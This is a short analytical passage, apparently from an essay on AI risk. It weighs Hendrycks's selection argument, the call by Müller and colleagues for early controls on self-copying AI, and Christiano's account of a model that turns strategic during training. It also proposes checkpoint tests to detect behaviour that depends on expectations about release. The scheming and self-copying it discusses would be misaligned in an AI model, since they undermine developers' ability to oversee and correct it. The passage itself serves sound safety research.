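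Hendrycks's argument would look much weaker if a few inspections kept such traits rare, systems with those traits had no advantage in several real markets, and closely supervised firms lasted as long as others. Müller and colleagues would be harder to persuade, because they want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive. They might accept that the danger is further off but still think that AI able to copy itself needs strict controls.

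In Christiano's version, training produces a strategic model before any customer chooses it, so market records would not settle whether this version is right. Developers could test it by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking when, if ever, its behavior starts to depend on its predictions about what will happen after release.
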